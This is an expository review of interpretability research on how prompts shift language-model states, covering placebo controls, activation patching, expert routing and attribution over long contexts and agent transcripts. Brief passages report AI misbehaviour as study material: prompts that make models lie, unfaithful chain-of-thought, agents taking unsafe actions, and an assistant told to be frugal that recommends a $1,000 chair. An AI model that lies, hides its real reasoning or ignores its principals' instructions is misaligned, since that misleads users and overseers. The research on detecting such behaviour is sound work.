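*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave 12 open models a classification question alone, after worked examples, and after random text of the same length as the examples. It measured how far the states moved as one minus their cosine similarity to the state for the question alone. Random text moved the states 11% to 79% as far as the examples did, depending on the model.

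The total shift caused by the examples hardly predicted how much they improved accuracy (a correlation of 0.20). Subtracting the shift caused by random text gave a better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten models, but this fell to 0.50 without the most extreme model. The remaining shift doesn't reflect content alone, since random text also differs from real examples in vocabulary and grammar.

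The 79% comes from Llama 3.3 70B. Worked examples lowered this model's accuracy on news topics from 58.3% to 55.9%, and stopping the last token from attending to the examples raised it to 59.3%. Ovcharov concludes that the examples actively harmed the model. But the test had only 204 questions, so the changes amount to five fewer correct answers and then seven more, and chance could explain both.

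Larger shifts can also accompany worse results. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), prompts containing only tests moved the states further, while leaving out the written task description made the programs less correct. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) fitted probes to three small models from 2018 and 2019. The probes were sometimes more accurate when random words were put before a text, and sometimes less accurate when relevant instructions were.

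A placebo context can also strengthen a finding. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a reminder meant to correct a bias shifted the model's sparse features, while an irrelevant reminder of similar length had smaller or inconsistent effects. *Rift* (2026) compares prompts for honest answers with longer prompts for lies. On a measure of how many directions the states spread over, the honest prompts scored 0.160 and the lying prompts 0.238. Padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens raised their score to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lying prompts' score, so length doesn't explain most of the difference. However, the lying prompts also contained role-play instructions, which the padding doesn't control for.

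The placebo must consist of tokens the model can attend to. Engineers often use "padding" to mean tokens hidden from attention. In models that encode position only as relative distance, such padding has almost no effect if it leaves the distances between visible tokens unchanged. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) made 29,463 comparisons for each such model and found no changed labels.

### Three adapted prompts and a placebo

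Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, combined a placebo with interventions. They used Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers, to give online comments any of five labels, such as "insult" or "threat". Starting from a short seed instruction, they adapted the model in three ways without changing its weights:

- GEPA has another language model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. One such instruction had about 1,850 tokens.
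- Prompt tuning puts trained vectors in front of the text, at the input only.
- Prefix tuning gives every layer extra trained keys and values.

Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure the overlap between predicted and correct labels. When the labels had to appear in a fixed order, the seed instruction scored 0.28, GEPA 0.62, prompt tuning 0.80 and prefix tuning 0.81. When order didn't matter, the seed instruction scored 0.61 and GEPA 0.66, while prompt tuning and prefix tuning scored the same as before. About 85% of GEPA's gain therefore came from better formatting. Ignoring order also removes more than 60% of the gain from the vectors trained by prompt tuning and prefix tuning, but they still improved the choice of labels considerably.

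With the seed prompt alone, the model already had much of the necessary information. A probe fitted on states from that prompt scored 0.75 by layer 10 and 0.79 at layer 18, well above the score of the seed model's own answers. Blocking attention to the added instruction or vectors returned performance to about the seed's level, so the improvement depended on attention to them.

The placebo was a length-matched padding prompt without task content, which lowered the score. To compare its effect on the states with that of the adapted prompts, let $\delta_i$ be the shift for comment $i$ at the last prompt token and $v$ the average shift over $N$ comments. The share of the movement that all comments have in common is

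$$\eta=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$$

If two comments shift by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average shift is (3, 0) and $\eta$ is 9/10, so the common part accounts for 90% of the movement. But the comments differ only in the small second number.

| Added context | Cosine similarity to seed state, layer 18 | $\eta$, layer 6 | $\eta$, layer 18 | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
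| GEPA | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.64 | Higher |
| Prompt tuning | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.57 | Higher |
| Prefix tuning | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.68 | Higher |
| Padding | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.48 | Lower |

Padding moved the states least, so it can't account for the full distance that the trained vectors moved them. But it produced the same pattern, with a large common shift in early layers and later a remainder spread over about 500 directions, compared with 476 to 573 for the useful prompts. Padding also made the seed-trained probe less accurate, as the useful prompts did. None of these measurements is enough on its own to identify a useful change.

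### Average shifts and individual shifts

Aleksandrov and colleagues then added the average shift to the seed model's state once, at the last prompt token. For prefix tuning, this recovered 1.9% of the improvement, the same as a random direction of equal length. For GEPA, the average shift recovered 2.3% and the random direction 2.4%. But GEPA's improvement was so small that the interval for the 2.3% figure runs from −12% to 17%.

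These additions were at most a fifth as long as the state. The cosine of 0.50 suggests that prefix tuning moves a state by about its own length, so the additions may have been too weak. But adding the average at full strength after the last layer lowered the score below the seed's for all six adapted models tested. Adding the prefix average at every generated token recovered about 9% of the improvement, and this figure may be too high because the researchers chose the layer and strength using the same comments they measured it on.

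In the instruction experiment by Cheng and Kriegeskorte, by contrast, an average shift changed the answers, even on texts they had not used to calculate it. The tasks may explain the difference. Their two instructions asked for different things, so all the answers had to change in a similar way. In the comment task, both prompts ask for the same labels. An improvement may require adding the label "insult" to one comment and removing it from another, which a constant shift is poorly suited to do.

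Transferring each comment's own shift had a much larger effect. Adding the full shift to a state from the source run gives the target run's state for the same comment, so this is ordinary activation patching. The researchers measured how much closer the next-token probabilities came to the target's:

$$R=1-\frac{\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p_{\text{patched}}\big)}{\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{target}}\,\|\,p_{\text{source}}\big)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

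The sums in $R$ run over comments $x$, and the sum in KL runs over possible next tokens $i$. KL is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. $R$ is 1 if the patch reproduces the target exactly, 0 if it leaves the divergence unchanged, and negative if it increases the divergence. Suppose the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the source gives them 0.5 and 0.5, and the patched run gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence falls from 0.368 to 0.037, so $R$ is 0.90.

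At layer 20, $R$ was 0.917 between GEPA and prompt tuning and 0.832 between GEPA and prefix tuning, averaged over both directions. The patch replaces the whole state at the last position, so the missing 8% to 17% must come from information the last five layers take from other positions.

The result is less surprising than it looks because a patch in a late layer carries the results of everything computed before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The result shows that most of the relevant difference has reached the last position by layer 20, but not how it got there. The two experiments also don't directly compare average and individual shifts, because the patches covered only the first answer token and ran between adapted prompts, whereas the average shifts started from the seed and used the score of the whole answer.

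### Reproducing the answers without the prompt

Another experiment by Aleksandrov and colleagues makes that comparison more directly. They trained a map that reads the seed model's last-layer state $h$ and predicts a correction:

$$\hat\delta = Wh+b$$

The model then generated its answer with this correction instead of the adapted prompt. In a control, the correction consisted only of the constant $b$, so it was the same for every comment.

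| Method to imitate | Adapted prompt | Learned correction | Constant correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0.633 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.777 | 0.759 | 0.604 |
| Prefix tuning | 0.805 | 0.765 | 0.543 |

The seed model scored 0.617 in this test. The full correction recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix tuning. The constant brought both below the seed model's score, so the useful part of the correction depends on the comment.

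The researchers caution that copying the behaviour doesn't show that the map works the same way as the prompt. The map acts after the last layer, whereas a prefix acts through attention in every layer. The map may just have learned to read out the label information that the probe had already found in the seed's states.

### When a moved state changes the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a moved state can also change which of the small MLPs, called experts, the router picks for a token. Aleksandrov and colleagues measured this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks 8 of 128 experts in each layer, and in gpt-oss-20b. If $u_e$ and $\tilde u_e$ are the shares of assignments that expert $e$ receives before and after adaptation, the displacement is

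$$D=\frac12\sum_e|\tilde u_e-u_e|$$

In Qwen, GEPA displaced 3% to 4% of assignments on the comments' tokens. The trained vectors displaced 11% to 17% in the first quarter of the layers and 5% to 8% in the last quarter.

To test whether these routing changes mattered, the researchers forced the unadapted Qwen to use each adapted model's routing for the user's message. This closed none of the 0.373 gap to prompt tuning and 0.034 of the 0.348 gap to prefix tuning. Forcing the original routing on the adapted models lowered performance by 0.014 for prompt tuning and 0.023 for prefix tuning, compared with 0.015 and 0.010 for random routing changes of the same size. On these tokens, most of the rerouting seems to accompany the improvement without causing it. The test doesn't cover routing while the model writes its answer.

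Yet training only the router produced a similar improvement, raising the unadapted model's score from 0.461 to 0.800. The fact that a component can produce an effect is therefore weak evidence that it does so in the case under study.

Prefixes can also reach the same score through different mechanisms. Two prefixes for Qwen, trained at different learning rates, both scored 0.807. Removing three rarely used experts only lowered the score to 0.803 with one prefix, but left the model unable to give a readable answer with the other.

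### A worked example: does an essay make answers bolder?

Suppose a researcher notices that a model gives bolder answers, even to unrelated questions, after a long essay in praise of risk-taking. The change could be due to the essay's view, its vocabulary, its length or chance. The numbers in the following design are invented.

The researcher uses an open model with 64 full-attention layers and writes 200 questions, each offering a bold and a cautious option, such as whether a bakery should open a second shop now or wait a year. The main measure is the logit of the bold option minus that of the cautious one, averaged over both orders of the options. The model also writes free-form answers, which raters score without knowing what came before the question.

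The researcher uses ten essays because a single one may have peculiarities. For each essay, the researcher prepares three control texts with the same number of tokens: neutral prose, the essay's words in random order, and an essay in the same style that argues for caution. The neutral prose must be visible to the model, since hidden text wouldn't show the effect of simply reading a long passage.

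The controls need checking too. In one benchmark used by *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, the "shuffled" prompts still contained all the original tests for 160 of 378 tasks. Here, the researcher could ask the model which view each shuffled text expresses, and discard those whose view it can still identify.

| Effect compared with no added text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four texts make answers bolder | Length, or having any text before the question |
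| Essay and shuffled words do, the others don't | Vocabulary |
| Both essays do, the others don't | A coherent essay on risk, whatever its view |
| Essay makes answers bolder, opposite essay more cautious | The essay's view |
| Only the original essay has an effect | Its view, or a less persuasive opposite essay |
| No text has a reliable effect | The first impression was chance |

Free-form answers vary between attempts, so the researcher has to sample repeatedly. Suppose the model picks the bold option 40% of the time without the essay and 46% with it. With 100 questions and one answer per question in each context, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, which is larger than the effect. Collecting twenty answers per question in each context reduces it to about 1.6 points if the effect is the same for every question. If the effect varies, the error is larger, and only adding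 more questions reduces the part due to that variation.

If the essay's view has an effect, masking can show which layers carry it to later positions. The researcher blocks all later positions from attending to the essay from a chosen layer upwards, but leaves the first token of the prompt visible because it may serve as an attention sink. If the effect disappears when the block starts at layer 11 but survives when it starts at layer 31, the information behind the effect passes from the essay to later positions in layers 11 to 30. If even a block from layer 60 removes the effect, the model still depends on the essay near the output. If the effect survives a block in every layer, the essay's content can't be the cause, and a likely cause is the gap in positions that the masked essay leaves. Running the same masks on the neutral prose shows how much effect the gap has by itself.

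### Patching the essay runs in both directions

Each essay has as many tokens as its opposite, so the question's tokens fall at the same positions in both runs and the researcher can patch their states from one run into the other. Patching a state from the bold run into the cautious run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the boldness. Patching in the other direction tests whether the state is necessary for the boldness. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different results. If an effect requires two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either removes the effect. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the effect back, but disrupting only one does not remove it.

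| Bold state into cautious run | Cautious state into bold run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder | Less bold | The state carries much of the effect |
| Bolder | Little change | Another route can also produce the effect |
| Little change | Less bold | The state works only with something else |
| Little change | Little change | The state matters little, or its role is hidden by backups and missing partners |

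Backup heads can make an important state look weak by compensating when its contribution is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these heads made up for about 70% of a lost contribution. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing each result with the effect of patching the same number of random components, and checking whether the patch changes other behaviours as well. Patching between two essays that both favour risk should change little.

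The researcher can also change the essay's stored states without changing its text. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses this design for descriptions of two meaningless zones. A model first writes the descriptions without steering. It then processes the same text while the experimenters steer its states on the tokens for one zone, which changes the KV cache. The visible words can't explain any average change in which zone the model later chooses.

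So far, the researcher should have used only 100 of the questions and five of the essays with their controls. Before looking at the rest, they write down which layers and states they will patch and the direction they expect each effect to take. If the patches work on the first half but fail on the second, the researcher probably chose states that fit only the first half's questions or essays.

### A ladder of claims

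*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates claims about correlation, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in one particular case. It found that about half of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, although language models did most of the classification. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. It asks researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed.

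In the essay study, the claims and the evidence they need could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The states differ after the essay | States for the same question with and without the essay, differing by more than rounding noise |
| The essay's view changes the states | Neutral, shuffled and opposite texts, with several examples of each |
| The essay's view makes answers bolder | The same controls applied to the answers, with repeated sampling and new questions |
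| The model reads the relevant content in layers 11 to 30 | Masking from different layers upwards, compared with masked neutral prose |
| This state can produce the effect | A patch into the cautious run that works better than matched random patches |
| The bold run depends on this state | A patch in the other direction, with a check for backups |
| This path carries the effect | Patches restricted to the path, in both directions, with tests of other paths and of new questions and essays |

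Showing that one component acts through another requires path patching, in which the researcher sends a component's changed output to only one chosen later component. Suppose attention head A affects the answer directly, and head B also reads A's output and amplifies the result. Ordinary patching of A and B can give the same results as it would if A worked only through B. The researcher can measure how much of the effect takes each path by sending A's changed output only to B, and then everywhere except B.

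## Does tracing still work on prompts of tens of thousands of tokens?

Researchers can trace some effects through prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, but so far they have done so only in small models or in coarse steps. Detailed maps of features mostly cover short prompts, because the computing resources needed to build them grow faster than the prompt's length.

### Memory and compute at 100,000 tokens

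A head's attention pattern is the table of weights between all pairs of positions. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it has 10 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) estimates that keeping every pattern of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers of 8 heads, would take 3.84 terabytes. That figure seems to be a mistake, because 34 × 8 × 20 gigabytes is 5.44 terabytes. Half of the entries are always zero because no position attends to later ones, and leaving these out would reduce the 5.44 terabytes to 2.72.

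A normal run doesn't need this much memory because it computes each pattern in small blocks and discards each block after use, so the problem arises only when a researcher wants to keep the patterns. Hidden states are easier to store because their number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. In a model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per state, they take 60 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens.

Patching instead takes a long time. Patching each state of Gemma 3 4B separately would take 100,000 tokens × 34 layers = 3.4 million runs, or more than a year at ten seconds per run. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) points out that the attention arithmetic in each run grows with the square of the prompt's length. The number of states grows in proportion to length, so the total grows with the cube, and a prompt ten times as long needs 1,000 times as much attention arithmetic. Gradient methods avoid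 the separate runs, but they only estimate the effects.

Attribution graphs also grow quickly with prompt length. With 235 active features per token, as in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would have 23.5 million feature nodes and up to 276 trillion links between them. To save memory, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps only the 7,500 most influential features, which at 100,000 tokens would be one feature for about every 13 tokens. *CodeCircuit* (2026) has a similar limit of 8,192 features and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, or little more than 100 tokens of English.

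Tracing even a small model's written reasoning can take more memory than a large graphics card has. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to trace all the tokens in reasoning from Llama-3.1-8B, and it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte card for two of four datasets. Tracing only selected tokens in each sentence cut peak memory by 48% to 55%. However, each resulting graph only includes sources from the same sentence, so it can't show the influence of a much earlier passage.

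### How Stream selects attention links

Stream looks for the strongest links in each attention pattern without computing the whole pattern. It works as follows:

1. Divide the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, or about a sentence.
2. For each block, divide the text it can attend to into $k$ stretches.
3. Cut each stretch in half. Score each half by comparing its first block with the current one, using the highest product of any query and key in the two blocks.
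4. Keep the $k$ halves with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until each remaining stretch is a single block.

Suppose a text has 1,024 blocks, or about 33,000 tokens, and $k$ is 8. For the last block, the first stretches are 128 blocks long, so seven rounds of halving reduce them to single blocks. Each round scores 16 halves, which makes 112 comparisons instead of 1,024. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of blocks and adds one round for each. Running time therefore grows as $T\log T$ for $T$ tokens, while memory grows in proportion to $T$. In Rosser and colleagues' measurements, a straight line fitted memory use well ($R^2=0.93$), but the $T\log T$ curve fitted running time less closely ($R^2=0.73$).

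Stream uses a single block to represent each half, so it may discard the crucial sentence in the first round if that sentence is in the middle of a stretch that starts with irrelevant text.

To choose $k$, Stream runs the model with only the selected links and searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model still produces its original next two tokens. It leaves the first three layers intact because their attention is less concentrated. Each run halves the range of possible values, so the search needs only a few runs. In the paper's tests, when the reduced model reproduced those two tokens, it usually reproduced the whole output.

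A successful run shows that the model could produce those two tokens without the discarded links, but not that it needed every remaining link. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims. Two tokens can also be a weak test because, in ordinary reasoning text, the next two may follow from the current sentence alone. A mask can therefore pass even if it omits an important link to an earlier page.

### Reasoning traces and a hidden fact

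The first case study used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Stream removed 97% to 99% of attention links on the model's solutions to mathematics problems, which were 3,000 to 10,000 tokens long. The blocks that received the most attention from later text still stood out.

The masks took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full patterns. Most of this saving probably comes from the block size, since one stored entry covers 32 × 32 = 1,024 links. But this also means the mask can't show which token in a block mattered.

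In the second case study, Gemma 3 1B had to retrieve a fact hidden in filler text. At lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, Stream removed 90% to 96% of links, and the link to the fact remained visible. Two consecutive tokens are a better criterion here because they come from the hidden fact. With stronger pruning, however, the model failed to retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed $k$, which removes a larger share of the links for later blocks because those blocks have more earlier text to link to.

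They also used the masks to look for routes through the layers. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the model found the fact with $k=6$ but not with $k=3$. Subtracting the smaller mask from the larger one left the links that only the successful run had. These links formed two routes from the fact to the output, one through blocks in the middle of the text and one through the last few blocks.

The subtraction narrows the search, but some of the extra links may have nothing to do with the fact. A stronger test would be to add back only the links on one route and check whether the model succeeds. The routes also leave out the MLPs and the residual stream, and the analysis covers only 1,000 tokens.

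Another difficulty is that, in the reasoning traces, the heads that focused most on a few blocks varied with length. A researcher therefore can't assume that the heads that are important in a short text will also be important in a long one.

### Resampling sentences in a chain of reasoning

The first case study builds on *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which traced influence between whole sentences. The paper used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

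Their main method doesn't look inside the model. To test a sentence, they go back to the point just before it and let the model continue 100 times. They also generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence. They then compare the two distributions of final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\text{answer}\mid \text{replacement differs from } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S)\big)$$

The condition on the left matters because the model often writes nearly the same sentence again. Counting those runs would make an important sentence look unimportant, so the researchers count only replacements with a sufficiently different meaning.

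In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, counting four bits for each of the five digits. In sentence 13, it introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which eventually led to the right answer of 19. Accuracy under resampling rose sharply at that sentence. The older method of stopping the model and forcing it to answer at once did not detect this change, because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

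Across the 20 solutions, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations. This is causal evidence about the text, because the researchers changed a sentence and measured the result, but it doesn't identify the layers or heads responsible.

Resampling also requires much more computation on long texts. For a solution with 144 sentences, 100 continuations per sentence and an average of about 2,100 tokens left to write, the model must generate roughly 30 million tokens. A solution ten times as long would require about 3 billion, because it has ten times as many sentences and each continuation is ten times as long.

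Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two methods that need less compute. One blocks attention to a sentence in all heads and layers, then measures how much the predictions in each later sentence change. Its results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The other method finds heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of 0.22 with its effects on later text.

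Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes effects through the sentences in between. But correlations this low mean that neither of the methods that need less compute can replace resampling for a particular sentence. The researchers add that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, and that a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives.

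### Tracing a response back in one pass

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that traces effects through all layers without a separate run for each token. The method processes a prompt twice, once as written and once with the tokens under study replaced by end-of-text tokens, and measures how much the log-probability of the same response falls. A single backward pass then divides the difference among the replaced tokens.

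Ordinary gradients describe only very small changes, so the method uses the actual differences between the two runs. For an attention head with weights $P$ and values $V$, the change in output $Y=PV$ is

$$\Delta Y=\bar P\,\Delta V+\Delta P\,\bar V$$

where the bars mark averages over the two runs. Suppose a token's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from 1 to 2. Its contribution to the output rises from 0.2 to 1.2. The formula assigns 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 of this increase to the value and 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the weight. DeltaTrace can therefore credit text that changed where a head attends, which an attribution graph with fixed attention weights leaves out. Similar rules cover linear-attention layers.

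The extra memory grows in proportion to the prompt's length, but the attention computation still grows with the square of that length. In tests on Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked tokens and measured how quickly the response became less probable. Of the seven methods tested, DeltaTrace had the best average score on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace, an older method, did better on the three tasks where the model had to look up several keys at once, but not on the three where it had to find several values for one key.

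The scores always add up to the measured difference, but a token's score isn't necessarily the effect of deleting that token alone. If two sentences contain the same fact, each may receive half the credit even though deleting just one of them changes nothing. The evaluation also covers only input-token scores, so it doesn't test whether the method identifies the layers that carried the effect.

Splitting a text into windows also saves time, but it suits long prompts less well. An analysis confined to one window can't detect influences from outside it, which are often what a researcher with a long prompt wants to find. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), overlapping windows cut the time for 1,000 texts of 2,048 tokens from 1,230 to 690 seconds and lowered a faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54.

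### One set of features for a whole message

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) instead reduces the number of features by averaging the hidden states over a whole message and training a sparse autoencoder on the averages. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each message then has about 128 active features per layer, whatever its length. An ordinary autoencoder with 128 active features per token has 32,000 for a 250-token message.

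Averaging removes details that vary from word to word and keeps what is common to the whole message. When the model wrongly stated that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, the averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary features represented only digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers picked this example by hand to show the contrast, so it doesn't show how often the advantage occurs.

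They also built attribution graphs from these features and checked the links with interventions. Such a graph can indicate that an early message influenced a later one, but not which word in the early message was responsible. It may also miss a code or a date that appears once in a long message, because averaging dilutes it.

### Tracing an agent's action through its transcript

Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The user's request, tool results and the model's own notes in an agent's transcript all affect its next action. Most tracing work on these transcripts looks for the text responsible for an action, not the layers involved. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) is an exception, tracing features through the steps where an agent uses its memory. It holds attention fixed, so it examines how the MLPs transform stored information after attention has retrieved it.

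Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal a transcript to the model one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the action $a$:

$$g_i=\log p(a\mid c_1,\dots,c_i)-\log p(a\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th step. The study then removed individual sentences from the steps with the largest gains. In one case, an assistant told to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The largest gain came from an earlier message where the user said an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. The study used Llama-3.1-70B, which is large for this research, but only eight transcripts, all constructed for the study.

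A larger test gives less encouraging results. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled the main cause of an action or refusal in 1,351 transcripts, some with nearly 100 steps. Revealing the steps one by one ranked the labelled cause first in 37% of cases, and removing each step in turn did so in 54%. Both methods did worse when the cause was further back:

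| Behaviour | Revealing steps: cause just before, earlier | Removing steps: cause just before, earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action | 100%, 47% | 100%, 12% |
| Unsafe action | 41%, 30% | 85%, 37% |
| Refusal | 18%, 13% | 95%, 45% |

The two perfect scores mean little because those transcripts offered only two candidates. The drop for earlier causes may have the same explanation as the half of the effect that survived in the three-layer toy model. Removing the original cause alone changes little if later steps repeat or build on it. The labels are also uncertain because a language model helped produce them and some actions have more than one plausible main cause.

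*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) addresses this problem by tracing backwards in stages. In one transcript, an airline agent tells a customer that insurance will provide a full refund. A single pass over the transcript points to the message just before, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist instead finds the earlier message in which the agent decided that the customer was eligible. It then traces that message to the customer's health reason and an insurance record.

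Across four open models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. A method can increase this share just by naming more messages, but a score that also penalises wrong links rose by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention-based methods. Language models that read the transcripts produced most of the reference answers, and humans checked a small part of them.

These results concern where the information in a response came from, which is not necessarily what caused the response inside the model. For half of the benchmark's sources, Tang and colleagues used small open models to analyse transcripts produced by GPT-4.1, so the attention weights did not come from the model that wrote the transcripts. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) take the same approach in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* and explicitly distinguish their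 task from causal attribution inside the acting model.

Their method traces one aspect of an action at a time, because an agent may cancel a booking because of a policy but choose which booking to cancel based on the user's message. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass through a small model, while removing each step in turn takes an average of 41 forward passes. A system that combines three small models, and calls a language model when they disagree, found the right source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best commercial model they tested.

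### What researchers have traced at what length

| Study | Model analysed | Length | What it traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeCircuit* | Gemma-2-2B | Up to 550 characters | Features at each token and layer |
| Bogdan and colleagues | 14-billion-parameter reasoning model | 4,208 tokens on average | Influence between sentences |
| Rosser and colleagues, reasoning | 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 3,000 to 10,000 tokens | Attention between blocks |
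| Rosser and colleagues, hidden fact | Gemma 3 1B | Up to 20,000 tokens, but 1,000 for routes | Attention between blocks |
| Tang and colleagues | Open models, mostly of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 17 or 27 messages on average, by source | Where information came from |

None of these studies follows features through every layer on a prompt of tens of thousands of tokens. The one that reaches 20,000 tokens covers only attention, in a model with a billion parameters.

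Researchers could reduce the number of runs by patching in stages, much as Qian and colleagues move from steps to sentences. Suppose a prompt has 50,000 tokens and the model has 60 layers. Patching every state separately takes 3 million runs. Dividing the prompt into 100 passages and testing each at 12 layers takes 1,200. If one passage of 500 tokens stands out, testing its 20 sentences at the same layers takes another 240 runs, and testing the 25 tokens of one sentence at all 60 layers takes 1,500. The total is 2,940 runs, about a thousandth of the original 3 million.

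This shortcut fails if the first round misses the right passage. When two passages each contain enough information to produce the answer, disrupting either one alone may have no effect, so the researcher would discard both. Testing all pairs of 100 passages at 12 layers would take another 59,400 runs. Using a method such as DeltaTrace to choose which pairs to test would require fewer runs.
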